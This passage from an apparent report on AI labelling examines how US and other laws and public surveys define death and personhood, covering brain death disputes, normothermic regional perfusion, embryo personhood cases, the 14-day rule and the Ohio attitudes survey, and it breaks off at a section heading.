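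People have proposed several ways to close the gap. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes one by Omelianchuk and colleagues, who would define brain death as the permanent loss of brain-stem reflexes, breathing and the capacity for consciousness. Other doctors would keep the examination but stop treating its result as biological death. Nevada wrote the Academy's guidelines into its law as the accepted medical standards after a lawsuit there raised doubts about which standards applied.

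Until 2023 the Academy maintained that no patient diagnosed as brain-dead by its criteria had recovered brain function. That year it conceded two false positives. Critics had long said that the absence of recoveries was partly self-fulfilling, since doctors usually withdraw support after the diagnosis, leaving the patient no chance to recover. Fitzsimmons and colleagues also cite research showing that some doctors skip or misread parts of the examination.

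These problems would have different effects on a model trained on doctors' declarations. If a doctor skips the breathing test, her label may simply be wrong, and a second doctor could correct it. If she follows the guideline exactly and the patient's hypothalamus is still working, a second doctor will give the same label, but their agreement would not settle whether the label is right under the Act.

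### Jahi McMath and the New Jersey exemption

Jahi McMath was thirteen when she had surgery for sleep apnoea in Oakland, California, in December 2013. She bled heavily afterwards and her heart stopped. Three days after the operation, doctors declared her brain-dead. Her family believed she was alive as long as her heart was beating, and they went to court to keep her on the ventilator. An independent neurologist confirmed the diagnosis, the judge accepted it, and California issued a death certificate.

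In January 2014 her family moved her to New Jersey, where doctors cared for her as a living patient. She stayed on a ventilator for more than four years, mostly in an apartment, and went through puberty. She died in June 2018 after internal bleeding, and New Jersey issued a second death certificate, with a date of death four and a half years after the one on the first.

Part of the disagreement was about the facts. Shewmon, the neurologist who had collected cases of long survival after brain death, examined McMath and studied videos her family had made. He concluded that she sometimes moved when asked to and had become minimally conscious. Other neurologists doubted that the videos showed this. According to Fitzsimmons and colleagues, the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope thinks that the Californian doctors did the tests properly but that the tests could not establish an irreversible loss. If Shewmon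 was right, the case is mainly evidence against the tests. It is weaker evidence about whether a patient who has lost all brain function is dead, because McMath would not have been such a patient.

But New Jersey could treat her as alive without settling any of this, because its law forbids doctors to declare death by brain criteria if doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs. Doctors must then continue treatment until the heart stops. *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* calls this the most notable departure from the UDDA. The exemption covers only religious objections, although Shewmon points out that people can also reject brain death on philosophical grounds.

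*Defining Death Anew* quotes the view of Morris Abram, who chaired the President's Commission, that one would expect "the same basic rule about who is dead" to apply across the United States. States differ, however, in how far they accommodate objections. California and New York require hospitals to accommodate a family's objection for a reasonable time, but the patient is still legally dead. Illinois asks doctors to take religious beliefs into account when they determine the time of death. Nevada generally requires doctors to withdraw support within 24 hours of declaring death.

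The Academy opposes open-ended accommodation. It holds that death is a biological fact that doctors can establish by uniform standards, and that continued treatment can give families false hope and deprive the dead of dignity. Supporters of exemptions reply that the families dispute that very claim about biology. They also expect exemptions to prevent some lawsuits and increase public trust. A family that rejects brain death may still decide to turn off the ventilator and let the patient die by the older criteria.

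Courts have disagreed about whether doctors need consent to carry out the tests. The breathing test requires doctors to disconnect the ventilator, which critics say can harm a patient who is badly injured but still alive. Courts in Virginia and Nevada held that doctors did not need consent, while courts in Montana and Kansas held that they did. The Academy agrees with the Virginia and Nevada courts, and Pope argues that testing whether someone is alive should be a legal exception to the usual consent requirement. Both sides accept that the patient is legally alive when the examination begins.

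If families have a right to refuse the test for brain death, patients whose families refuse will have no brain-death label. These patients are likely to come disproportionately from communities that reject the concept, so the remaining records used to train a model would show more agreement than there is.

States also attach different consequences to a diagnosis of brain death. Nevada requires doctors to continue support for a brain-dead pregnant patient if the fetus will probably survive to birth. In *Munoz v. JPS Hospital*, a Texas court held that the state's law against withdrawing life-sustaining treatment from pregnant patients did not cover a brain-dead woman, because treatment cannot sustain the life of someone who is already dead. More than 90% of US hospitals have no guidance on the fetus in their brain-death policies.

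### Britain and Japan

The United Kingdom has no statute that defines death. Its courts follow the medical profession's code of practice, which treats a patient as dead when she has lost both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe, with no prospect of regaining either. Doctors establish this by testing the brain stem. They have never had to show that every brain function has stopped, so a patient whose hypothalamus still releases hormones does not raise the legal problem she would in the United States. The second definition in the Uniform Law Commission's draft would have brought American law close to the British standard.

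Japan ties brain death to organ donation. Under its Organ Transplant Act of 1997, doctors could legally determine brain death only if the patient had agreed in writing to both the determination and the donation, and the family did not object. Since 2010, the family can agree for a patient who had not refused. In practice, doctors make the legal determination only when the patient may become a donor. Two patients with the same injury can therefore differ in legal status because only one is going to donate organs. The President's Commission had objected to the Kansas statute for a similar reason.

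British and American doctors would agree about most brain-dead patients, and the Japanese rule gives the same answer once a family has agreed to donation. A model could learn all three systems if its input included the country and what the patient and family had decided. It could then apply each country's law, but nothing it had learned would show which law draws the line correctly.

### Restarting circulation after death

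Disputes about brain death concern a small share of patients. Fitzsimmons and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2% of hospital deaths are declared by brain criteria. Circulatory death seemed much less controversial until surgeons began restarting circulation in donors who had just been declared dead.

The technique, normothermic regional perfusion, begins after a family has decided to withdraw life support because there is no hope of meaningful recovery. Once the patient's circulation has stopped, doctors wait a few minutes to make sure it does not restart by itself, then declare death. AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026), a statement from the association of organisations that recover organs, explains that the treating team makes this decision independently of the recovery organisation. Surgeons then block the arteries to the brain and connect a pump that sends warm, oxygen-rich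 blood through the organs. The abdominal form supplies organs such as the liver and kidneys. The thoracoabdominal form also supplies the heart and lungs, and the heart can beat again inside the donor's chest.

The organs deteriorate less, so surgeons can transplant more of them. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for an organ. Donation after circulatory death is also growing quickly. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the US transplant system, reports in *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP)* that these donors made up 49.2% of deceased donors in 2025, up from 36.1% in 2023.

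Critics say the pump removes the reason for declaring the donor dead. "It's taking organs from people who are no longer dead," the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross said in NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026). In her view, doctors can declare circulatory death only if nobody will try to restore circulation, and in this procedure the surgical team restores it minutes later. Capron, who had led the work on the UDDA's wording, and the lawyer Alexandra Glazier wrote in the title of a 2022 article that the procedure and US legal standards for death "are not aligned".

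In 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the transplant system, asked its ethics committee to examine the procedure. The committee found "serious ethical concerns" about whether the procedure was consistent with the dead donor rule (McMahon and Fox, 2023, *Ethical Analysis of Normothermic Regional Perfusion*). It thought the concerns might be less serious for the abdominal form, and it declined to judge whether either form was legal. The final version of its paper described compliance with the rule as "unclear" (OPTN, 2024).

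Surgical teams reported cases in which blood seemed to have reached the donor's brain. The transplant surgeon Claire Morgan, who first reported such cases to HRSA, told NPR that teams had seen "signs of life". In September, HRSA (2025) ordered the network to set up a working group on safety. In November, the network's president, John Magee (2025), told surgeons in a safety notice that the most failsafe method available was to cut the arteries to the brain and let them drain. Blood that leaks past a clamp then runs out of the open artery instead of flowing into the head.

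OPTN's May 2026 *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* repeated this advice and told teams not to give donors paralysing drugs, which could hide an attempt to breathe. If a donor showed signs of life, the team was to return her immediately to the care of her own doctors. Under this advice, doctors may in effect have to take back a declaration of death.

It is not always clear what counts as a sign of life. OPTN's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP) Workgroup* (2026) records a June 2026 meeting where members disagreed about whether movements of the diaphragm and similar signs show that blood has reached the brain or can come from the spinal cord alone. Several members thought the research did not settle the question. Members agreed that the organ team should pause if it saw anything worrying and let the patient's own doctors decide.

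On 6 November 2026 the network's board approved the first national policy on the procedure, which takes effect on 6 December. It requires surgeons to clamp, cut and drain the arteries to the brain, and recommends against paralysing drugs. The board used an emergency process that allowed no public comment before the vote. Morgan doubts that the policy adds much protection, because most surgeons already clamp and drain the arteries. The bioethicist Matthew DeCamp called it "the cart before the horse", since nobody has resolved the basic objections to the procedure.

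HRSA's director of transplantation, Raymond Lynch, replied that the procedure is ethical and, "if it is done properly, it is safe". HRSA stresses that perfusion begins only after a declaration of death and restores circulation to just one region of the body. It acknowledges that some brain function may remain when doctors declare circulatory death, but says the waiting period and the blocked arteries ensure that this function has stopped before surgeons remove organs. The passage on the definition of death in OPTN's *Response to Questions from the Community* is also about keeping blood out of the brain.

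This answers the worry that a donor might regain some awareness, but not Ross's objection, which would stand even if the clamps always worked. To answer her, a defender must explain why circulation in the chest and abdomen doesn't count. The most natural reason is Bernat's view that a stopped heart is death only because it leads to the loss of the brain's functions. If he is right, a pump that leaves the brain without blood does not bring the donor back to life. Some supporters of the procedure would change the law to say so, but the UDDA makes the loss of circulation a separate ground for death.

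*Barriers and solutions for introducing donation after circulatory death (DCD) in Japan* reports that the European Society for Organ Transplantation prefers "permanent" to "irreversible" in the definition of death. "Permanent" means that circulation will not recover naturally and nobody attempts to restart it. Perfusion looks like an attempt to restart it, so changing the word would not be enough to make the procedure consistent with the definition, unless the definition covers only circulation to the brain.

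A defence that relies on the brain faces the objection that, if the brain has not irreversibly stopped working when surgeons block its arteries, they may be causing the death that the dead donor rule requires them to wait for. The Catholic bishops raised this possibility in their 2023 letter. The commentator Wesley J. Smith makes the charge in his title, *New Organ Transplant Rule Allows Organ Procurement Surgeons to Cause Brain Death* (Smith, 2026). Defenders can reply that the patient's brain was going to remain without blood anyway, because she or her family had chosen to let her die. That is true, but once the pump is running, the brain has no blood because surgeons have blocked its arteries, rather than because the heart has stopped.

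Other countries face the same problem. Britain had a national protocol by June 2021 (Watson, 2021, *UK Protocol for Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP)*). British programmes have at times suspended the thoracoabdominal form while they investigated concerns about it. *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* (Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues, 2026), which Bernat co-authored, reports on a European conference that looked for common ground.

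### Four patients under four rules

The table applies four rules to the patients in these disputes. The older rule is based only on heartbeat and breathing, even if a machine maintains them. The higher-brain rule is based on consciousness. No US state has adopted it, although *A survey of American neurologists about brain death* found that neurologists most often justified brain death by this kind of idea. The last column gives the result if the patient had a religious objection to brain death.

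| Patient | Older heart-and-lung rule | UDDA | Higher-brain rule | New Jersey, religious objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-dead, on a ventilator | alive | dead (disputed if hormone release continues) | dead | alive |
| Vegetative, breathing unaided | alive | alive | dead (disputed) | alive |
| Circulation stopped five minutes ago, no resuscitation planned | dead | dead (disputed) | dead (disputed) | dead (disputed) |
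| The same donor during perfusion | alive (disputed) | dead (disputed) | dead (disputed) | dead (disputed) |

Under the higher-brain rule, the vegetative patient is dead only if she has permanently lost consciousness, which doctors often cannot establish. After five minutes without circulation, people disagree about whether "irreversible" means that nobody could restore the lost functions or that nobody will. During perfusion, someone applying the older rule would have to decide whether a pump that supplies only part of the body counts as maintaining circulation.

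New Jersey's exemption does not apply to a declaration of circulatory death, so the last two entries in its column match the UDDA's. But if a critic argues that, because of the pump, the donor no longer meets the circulatory criterion for death, a doctor elsewhere might answer that she is dead because her brain has by now stopped completely. A doctor in New Jersey could not give that answer for a patient with a religious objection.

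Some of these answers also depend on what people intend to do. Suppose two patients' hearts stopped five minutes ago and their bodies are in the same condition. One had refused resuscitation, and her doctors have declared her dead. The other had not, and her doctors are still giving her chest compressions to save her life. A hospital system given only their heart monitor readings and blood tests could not determine which patient was legally dead.

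## How the law has drawn and redrawn the boundary of personhood

The same embryo can count as a person under one law but not another. In 2018 a woman in Phoenix, Arizona, took abortion pills when she was about eight weeks pregnant, and her ex-husband, Mario Villegas, later sued the clinic. Reason reported that one judge let him represent the embryo's estate, while another refused to treat the embryo as a "person" under the state's wrongful-death statute, so relatives could not sue over its death under that law.

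The two judges could have agreed about embryology and still ruled differently, because the laws they applied have different purposes. Probate law determines who may handle someone's property and legal claims, while wrongful-death law determines whose death entitles relatives to damages. Criminal and constitutional law draw further boundaries, using "person", "child" or "human being".

In 1970, California's supreme court ruled that a man who had attacked his pregnant ex-wife and killed the fetus had not committed murder. The fetus was old enough to survive outside the womb, but the court held that it was not a "human being" under the murder statute. Legislators then protected the fetus without declaring it a human being, by changing the definition of murder to the unlawful killing of "a human being, or a fetus", with an exception for abortion.

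Embryos outside the womb raise the further question of whether they are property. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory, often produces more embryos than a patient will use, and clinics freeze the rest. Americans have filed more than 500 court cases over frozen embryos since 1980, many of them after a divorce, according to *You're getting a divorce. What happens to the frozen embryo?* (Sweet, 2026). The highest courts of nine states have ruled on such disputes without agreeing on a standard. Tennessee's supreme court held in 1992 that frozen embryos are neither persons nor property but something in between that deserves special respect.

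The table shows how six laws treat two embryos.

| Law | What it governs | Frozen embryo | Eight-week embryo in the womb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteenth Amendment, as interpreted in 1973 | constitutional rights | not a person | not a person |
| Federal Unborn Victims of Violence Act, 2004 | violent federal crimes | not covered | separate victim, except in an abortion |
| Louisiana statute, 1986 | treatment of IVF embryos | legal person | not covered |
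| Georgia statute, 2019 | general meaning of "natural person" | not covered | natural person |
| Alabama wrongful-death act, as interpreted in 2024 | parents' suits for damages | child | child |
| Arizona wrongful-death statute, as interpreted in 2024 | relatives' suits for damages | not a person | not a person |

Louisiana's statute covers an embryo only until it reaches a womb, while Georgia's covers only embryos in a womb. A model would need information about the legal purpose as well as the embryo's location to learn these laws.

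### What Roe and Dobbs left open

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that banned abortion except to save the woman's life. Texas argued that a fetus is a "person" under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take a person's life without due process of law. Roe's lawyers conceded that their case would fail if this was right, but Texas conceded that no court had ever said so. The justices examined the Constitution's other uses of the word, such as in the qualifications for members of Congress, and found that nearly all of them apply only after birth. They concluded that "person" in the Amendment does not include the unborn.

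Texas's own laws treated a fetus differently from a person who had been born. Someone who performed an abortion with the woman's consent faced two to five years in prison, while killing a child during delivery carried a sentence of five years to life. The homicide statute protected only people already born.

Texas also argued that life begins at conception, regardless of what the Amendment means by "person". The Court declined to decide when life begins, writing that judges were in no position to speculate when doctors, philosophers and theologians could not agree. The justices cited views ranging from that of the Stoics, who thought life began at birth, to that of the Catholic Church, which had placed it at conception only since the 19th century. They also noted new research that described conception as a process that takes time, which would make it a less exact boundary than it seems.

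The Court still had to decide when states could ban abortion, and it chose viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb. In 1973, viability usually came at about 28 weeks of pregnancy and sometimes at 24. Because the Court counted survival "with artificial aid", better incubators could move the line earlier even though fetuses had not changed.

The Court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). The majority called viability an arbitrary line and quoted a long-standing criticism that *Roe* had defined viability, as the ability to survive outside the womb, without explaining why the state's interest in protecting a fetus should become decisive at that point. The majority took no view on whether or when a fetus has the rights people have after birth, and left abortion law to the states. The dissenting justices objected that a state could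 now impose its own moral view on pregnant women. A few months later, the Court declined to hear a Rhode Island case about whether a fetus has constitutional rights.

The line set in *Roe* lasted 49 years, and the Court abandoned it without any new discovery about fetuses. The majority noted that nobody defending *Roe* claimed new science had changed the moral question.

### Alabama's frozen embryos

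In December 2020 a patient wandered into the embryo storage area of a fertility clinic in Mobile, Alabama, picked up several frozen embryos and dropped them. Three couples sued under an 1872 state law that lets parents claim damages for the death of a minor child. A trial judge dismissed their wrongful-death claims, but in February 2024 the state's highest court allowed them in *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine* (Alabama Supreme Court, 2024).

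Justice Jay Mitchell started from earlier Alabama rulings that unborn children are "children" under the 1872 law. He then considered whether the law contained an unwritten exception for embryos outside the womb, and found none. If doctors could one day grow a baby to full term in an artificial womb, he argued, the clinic's argument would imply that she was not a child, because she was neither born nor inside her mother. This is a good objection to a rule based only on location. But it does not show that a newly fertilised egg is a child, since someone could count the full-term baby as a child because of her development.

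The vote was 7–2, and Justice Greg Cook argued in dissent that "minor child" did not have this meaning in 1872. *IVF and the Original Meaning of "Minor Child"* (Federalist Society, 2024) describes the decision as the first in the United States to count frozen embryos as children under a wrongful-death statute. An Illinois trial judge let a couple bring a similar claim in 2005, as Winnick reported in *Court weighs in on embryos*, but a higher court later rejected it.

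The clinic had warned that the ruling would make IVF more expensive and freezing embryos impractical. The majority replied that those concerns were for the legislature to address, according to Professional Negligence Law Reporter. Three large IVF providers paused their services, and legislators acted within three weeks. The 19th (2024) reported that a bill to protect IVF passed the House 81–12 and the Senate 29–1. Terri Collins, who had sponsored Alabama's near-total abortion ban in 2019, also sponsored this bill in the House.

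Legislators left in place the court's classification of frozen embryos as children but removed its main consequence. Their law, now in the Alabama Code, bars lawsuits and prosecutions over "damage to or death of an embryo" during IVF services. Legislators could therefore vote for IVF while still believing that embryos are children. A model that learned only which entities Alabama calls children would have missed the change that allowed clinics to reopen.

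### The disputes of 2026

The Alabama ruling inspired a lawsuit in Utah, where an anti-abortion ministry called Voice for the Voiceless sued seven fertility clinics in April 2026 for discarding unused embryos. *Suit In Utah Challenges IVF Disposal of Non-Implanted Embryos* (Religion Clause, 2026) quotes the complaint, which describes the embryos as "live human beings" and argues that clinics could limit fertilisation to the eggs they intend to implant. The group's president, Kriss Martenson, went further in an interview for *Lawsuits challenging embryo disposal could hinder IVF* (States Newsroom, 2026), saying he did not believe anyone could practise IVF without breaking the law.

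Alabama's legislators passed their statute a century before IVF, so they cannot have had a view about frozen embryos. Utah extended its wrongful-death law to unborn children in 2011, when IVF was common. After the Alabama ruling, KSL NewsRadio reported the argument that Utah's legislators knew how much people valued IVF and would not have meant to prevent it. If so, the Utah law leaves out frozen embryos because legislators took their exclusion for granted. Readers cannot tell from a statute's wording whether legislators overlooked a case or thought the answer too obvious to write down.

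In July 2026, the Arizona judge who had rejected Villegas's wrongful-death claim awarded him $67,500 because the clinic had not given his ex-wife all the information that the state's consent law required. Nobody claimed that she had been tricked or pressured. Most of the money compensated Villegas for his own injuries, so the award does not imply that the embryo was a person. He appealed in October. Rinkunas (2026) reports in *Arizona Man Appeals $67,000 Award Over Ex-Wife's Abortion* that his lawyer wants the state's supreme court to decide whether "prenatal children" are persons under the Arizona Constitution, which voters amended in 2024 to protect abortion until viability. The lawyer said that recognising embryos as persons would not ban abortion but would require courts to balance the two sets of rights.

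In June 2026, the US federal government adopted the language of personhood for frozen embryos without changing their legal status. *Embryo Adoption Awareness and Services* (HHS Office of Population Affairs, 2026), a notice offering up to $1.9 million in grants, described them as "children who already exist and are in need of a family". Agencies that receive the money must screen prospective parents much as they would for an ordinary adoption, and should protect the child's right to know her biological origins. But the notice also refers to embryo "donation" and forbids payment for "human tissues", terms that people don't normally use for children.

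A Kentucky judge struck down language in the state's abortion ban that defined human life as beginning at conception, after a Jewish woman argued that it violated her religious freedom. The state appealed. A Kansas bill to ban the destruction of embryos failed in committee. Louisiana bans this, but clinics there ship unused embryos to other states for storage.

These differences affect people who have no wish to test the law. Allison Mertzman and her wife lived in California and stored nine embryos in Michigan. *IVF Patients, Doctors Navigate Fetal Personhood Laws' Unknowns* (Weinstock, 2026) reports that after *Dobbs* the couple worried they might be held responsible if the embryos were damaged while passing through a state that treats embryos as persons, and that they asked the clinic to destroy all nine.

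### The case for personhood from fertilisation, and the case against

Supporters of drawing the line at fertilisation say that a new human being begins to exist then. In *Embryo* (2008), the philosophers Robert George and Christopher Tollefsen argue that an embryo is a whole human organism that directs its own growth, and that every adult is the same organism as the embryo she once was. If killing an adult is wrong because of what she is, and not because of what she can currently do, then killing her as an embryo would have been wrong too. Supporters add that every later line is arbitrary or excludes people we all want to protect. The *Dobbs* majority similarly objected that if personhood depends on self-awareness or reasoning, as some philosophers hold, young children might not qualify.

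Many opponents reply that an organism needs some kind of mind before its interests can count as much as a woman's. An early embryo has no brain and has never felt anything. They also point out that an embryo can split into twins during its first two weeks, so it is unclear which person, if any, was there from the start. Defenders answer that a flatworm is one animal until someone cuts it in half, even though two worms can grow from the pieces.

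The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1971 that abortion can be permissible even if the fetus is a person, because no person has a right to use someone else's body without consent. Her argument avoids the dispute over when personhood begins, but it does not apply to frozen embryos, which are not using anyone's body. Arguments based on the embryo's or fetus's lack of a mind do apply to frozen embryos, but their defenders have to explain why a newborn, whose mind is less developed than that of many animals, should have full protection.

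Others object mainly to the label's legal consequences. The National Women's Law Center's *Why the Trump Administration is Calling Embryos "Children" & Why It's Dangerous* (2026) calls the federal notice part of a strategy to ban abortion nationwide. It warns of limits on IVF and contraception, and of more surveillance and prosecution of pregnant people. *Unfreezing the New Voices for Life* (The Washington Stand, 2026) welcomes the notice for respecting the life of every human embryo. Someone could accept the Center's warnings and still think an embryo is a person, because a harmful policy can rest on a true premise. The warnings are a stronger reason not to write personhood into a statute than to deny that an embryo is a person, because courts may apply the statute for purposes legislators never intended.

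Susan Crockin, who teaches reproductive technology law at Georgetown, raised a practical problem with the Utah suit. She asked what clinics should do with embryos that cannot survive because of genetic defects, if every embryo is legally a person. A supporter of the suit could answer that a person with a fatal condition is still a person, but would then have to decide whether clinics must keep these embryos frozen forever.

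### Fourteen days

The best-known rule about embryo research does not depend on deciding whether an embryo is a person. In 1984 a British government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. An American advisory board had proposed the same limit in 1979. The British Parliament made it law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it as a law or a guideline.

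The committee members said that the question of when personhood begins mixes facts with moral judgments, so they asked directly how people ought to treat embryos. They acknowledged that development is continuous and that no stage is biologically more important than the rest, but they thought the public needed a precise limit. They set it just before the usual appearance of the primitive streak, a groove that marks the future axis of the body. At that point an embryo does not yet have the beginnings of a nervous system, and afterward it can only rarely split into twins.

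Three of the sixteen committee members opposed all research on embryos, and people who believe in personhood from fertilisation have never accepted the fourteen-day limit. The limit was an agreement about what researchers could do, reached by people who still disagreed about the embryo's moral status. It also had a practical advantage, because laboratories can count days, whereas inspectors could argue about whether an embryo has become an individual.

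For more than thirty years the limit hardly restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two teams grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Calls to extend it soon followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past the limit from its list of forbidden experiments and called for public discussion. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator proposed the same in 2024, which would require a change in the law.

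Supporters of the longer limit want to study the third and fourth weeks, when the body plan forms and some miscarriages and birth defects originate. One reason to stop at 28 days is that scientists can study later stages using tissue from abortions. Critics object that a limit does little to restrain research if it is extended as soon as it prevents an experiment. That objection is too strong against Warnock's committee, which had always presented 14 days as a choice that Parliament could revisit, but it has more force against anyone who told the public that day 14 had a special moral significance.

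### Embryos that nobody conceived

Scientists can now use stem cells to grow structures that resemble human embryos, without an egg or sperm. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described a model that looked much like a 14-day embryo after eight days in the laboratory. Hanna hopes such models will provide tissue for transplants. The 14-day rule counts from fertilisation, which these models do not undergo.

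Until recently, anything that looked and developed like a human embryo had come from an egg and might have become a baby. Lawmakers could define an embryo by its origin, its structure or its potential and cover the same things. These definitions can disagree about embryo models, just as heartbeat and brain function could disagree about death once ventilators came into use. A model is not an embryo by origin, but it might be one by structure. Its potential is unknown, and the direct test would be to put one in a woman's womb, which scientific guidelines forbid. In 2023, Chinese researchers put monkey embryo models into female monkeys and saw early signs of pregnancy that soon faded.

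Countries differ in whether their law treats embryo models as embryos. Australia's regulator has treated one type of model as an embryo because the country's legal definition does not depend only on fertilisation. Britain's embryo statute does not cover models, and scientists there follow a voluntary code. According to McKay (2026), in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming*, no law in the United States determines when a model becomes an embryo.

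People who agree about every ordinary embryo could also disagree about embryo models. If an embryo is a person because it is a human organism that directs its own growth, a sufficiently complete model would be a person too, but if personhood depends on fertilisation, no model could be one. Supporters of embryo personhood have rarely had to choose between these reasons.

### Adriana Smith

In February 2025 doctors in Atlanta, Georgia, declared Adriana Smith, a 30-year-old nurse, brain-dead after finding blood clots in her brain. She was about nine weeks pregnant. Her mother, April Newkirk, said doctors told the family that the state's abortion law required them to keep Smith's body on a ventilator until the fetus could survive outside the womb. Newkirk thought the decision should have been the family's, though she did not say she would have ended the support.

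Georgia's law bans most abortions after about six weeks and defines a "natural person" to include an unborn child in the womb. The state's attorney general, Chris Carr, said the law did not require doctors to keep a brain-dead woman on life support, because turning off a ventilator is not intended to end a pregnancy. State senator Ed Setzler, a sponsor of the law, nevertheless thought the hospital had acted properly in keeping Smith on life support. The hospital said it had relied on medical expertise and legal guidance to comply with the abortion law and other state laws. In June, doctors delivered a boy weighing less than two pounds by caesarean section, and they took her off life support a few days later.

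Under Georgia law, Smith was dead and the fetus was a natural person, but neither status determined what her doctors had to do. A duty not to kill a fetus does not obviously include a duty to maintain a dead woman's body for the fetus's sake, and a declaration of death does not settle who decides what happens to the body.

### Companies, rivers, elephants and AI systems

Companies are the most familiar non-human legal persons. They can own property, sign contracts and appear in court, and US courts have given them some constitutional rights. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person as part of a settlement with Māori communities that regard the river as an ancestor. Two appointed guardians act on its behalf. An Indian court gave the Ganges and Yamuna rivers the same status that year, but India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months.

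Elephants have had less success in court than rivers. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a US advocacy group, asked New York's courts to free an elephant named Happy from the Bronx Zoo through habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention. It argued that elephants' freedom deserves protection because they are intelligent and self-aware. New York's highest court rejected the claim 5–2 in 2022, holding that the procedure protects the liberty of human beings. Colorado's supreme court unanimously rejected a similar case about five elephants in 2025.

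Mental capacity does not explain why the river gained legal personhood and the elephants did not, since only the elephants can suffer in captivity. New Zealand's parliament wanted to protect the river and honour an agreement, and legal personhood helped it do both. The elephants' lawyers asked judges to extend a right that might then apply to many other animals. A model trained on these decisions as labels for the moral sense of "person" would learn that a river matters more than an elephant, which neither the parliament nor the courts claimed.

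Some US states ruled out personhood for AI systems before any court had to consider it. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and each law also excludes animals and parts of the natural environment. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems non-sentient. A legislature can decide whether an AI system may own property or be sued, but its declaration would not affect whether the system feels anything.

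### Why death got a shared rule and the embryo did not

US states share a rule on brain death, with exceptions such as New Jersey's. Many countries adopted a stipulated limit on embryo research without agreeing on what an embryo is. Rules on the status of embryos and fetuses differ from place to place.

Better scientific knowledge does not explain why the law reached a shared rule on brain death but not on embryos. The parties in the embryo cases mostly agree about what happens at fertilisation, while neurologists have argued for decades about what a brain-dead body can do.

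A more promising explanation is that people with different ideas of death could support the same test, whereas theories of personhood place its start at moments weeks or months apart, such as fertilisation, the first capacity to feel, viability and birth. A law that satisfies one group will therefore usually offend another. But a common limit does not require overlapping theories. The 14-day rule spread despite opposition from people who thought even day one was too late for research, because enough others could accept some research under strict conditions.

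Who bears the burden of a rule also matters. Most people think a brain-dead patient gains nothing from further treatment, and declaring her dead allows others to receive her organs. Protecting a fetus requires the use of a woman's body. That helps explain the conflict over abortion, but the status of frozen embryos is also disputed, although nobody is pregnant with them. The effect on others also mattered in Smith's case. Doctors and family could agree that she was dead, but their agreement was of little use once someone else's survival depended on her body.

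The *Dobbs* majority blamed *Roe* for taking the question of abortion away from voters. State legislatures did agree to recognize brain death, which gives some support to leaving such questions to them. But they have passed differing abortion laws since 2022, and the attempt to revise the Uniform Determination of Death Act also failed. Negotiation may work best on questions that have not yet become political. If so, the lack of political conflict explains the agreement on brain death at least as much as negotiation does.

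The 14-day rule also suggests caution in treating a long-standing law as evidence of what people believe. A legal limit can last for decades because people agree with it, or because few of them have had a reason to cross it. The 14-day rule looked settled while nobody could grow an embryo past that point, and scientists began asking to change it soon after they could. Similarly, most families never encounter the rule on brain death.

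## Surveys of what people count as dead or as a person

Surveys show what people other than legislators and judges count as dead or as a person. Researchers describe a case and ask a question about it, which is also how developers collect labels. The surveys are therefore a good guide to how annotators would answer, and they also show how much the answers depend on the question.

### Three patients in Ohio

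Siminoff, Burant and Youngner surveyed 1,351 adults in Ohio for *Death and organ procurement* (2004) by calling random telephone numbers. They developed their questions with 12 focus groups and a pilot study. Interviewers described three hypothetical patients and asked whether each one was dead and whether the respondent would donate that patient's organs.

| Patient | Legal status | Respondents who called the patient dead |
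|---|---|---|
| Brain-dead | dead | 86.2% |
| In a coma | alive | 57.2% |
| In a persistent vegetative state | alive | 34.1% |

If developers kept only the majority label for each patient, they would teach a model that comatose patients are dead. They could not detect this error from the votes alone, because a survey measures how many people hold a view, not whether it is right.

The respondents knew much less about the law than their answers on the first patient suggest. Over 98% had heard of brain death, but only 33.7% believed that a brain-dead person is legally dead. At least 52% must have called the first patient dead without believing that brain death is legally death. *Many people still misunderstand "brain death" and its relation to organ donation*, a US government summary of the survey, adds that 28% thought brain-dead patients can still hear, so at least 14% must have called the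 patient dead while believing this. Some of them may not have connected the two questions, and others may have used "dead" to mean something like "beyond recovery".

Many answers don't fit any of the main rules for death either. Under each rule, a comatose patient and a vegetative one have the same status if both have permanently lost consciousness. Yet at least 23% of respondents called the comatose patient dead but not the vegetative one. They may have judged by whether the patient was ever awake, or whether they imagined her breathing without a machine.

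A third of respondents (33.5%) would donate the organs of at least one patient they had classed as alive, which seems to violate the dead donor rule. But nearly 60% wrongly thought that doctors turn off the respirator before surgeons take the organs, so some who seemed willing to break the rule may have pictured a patient who would die first.

In *Abandon the Dead Donor Rule or Change the Definition of Death?* (2004), the bioethicist Robert Veatch noted that a majority of respondents would allow surgeons to take organs from patients in an irreversible coma or a vegetative state, either because they considered these patients dead or because they would donate anyway. He pointed out that lawmakers could respond by making an exception to the dead donor rule or by widening the definition of death. Veatch thought widening the definition would be easier and less controversial, provided that people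 could opt out on grounds of conscience, because an exception would authorise surgeons to kill. Surgeons could take the same organs under either law, but the choice matters for an AI system that must not kill people, since the operation would count as killing someone only under the exception.

Anyone collecting labels has to decide whether to ask annotators for their own view, their understanding of the law, or what they think doctors are allowed to do. If the question is only "Is this patient dead?", each annotator chooses which of these to answer, and the label does not record that choice.

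### Organ removal described as killing

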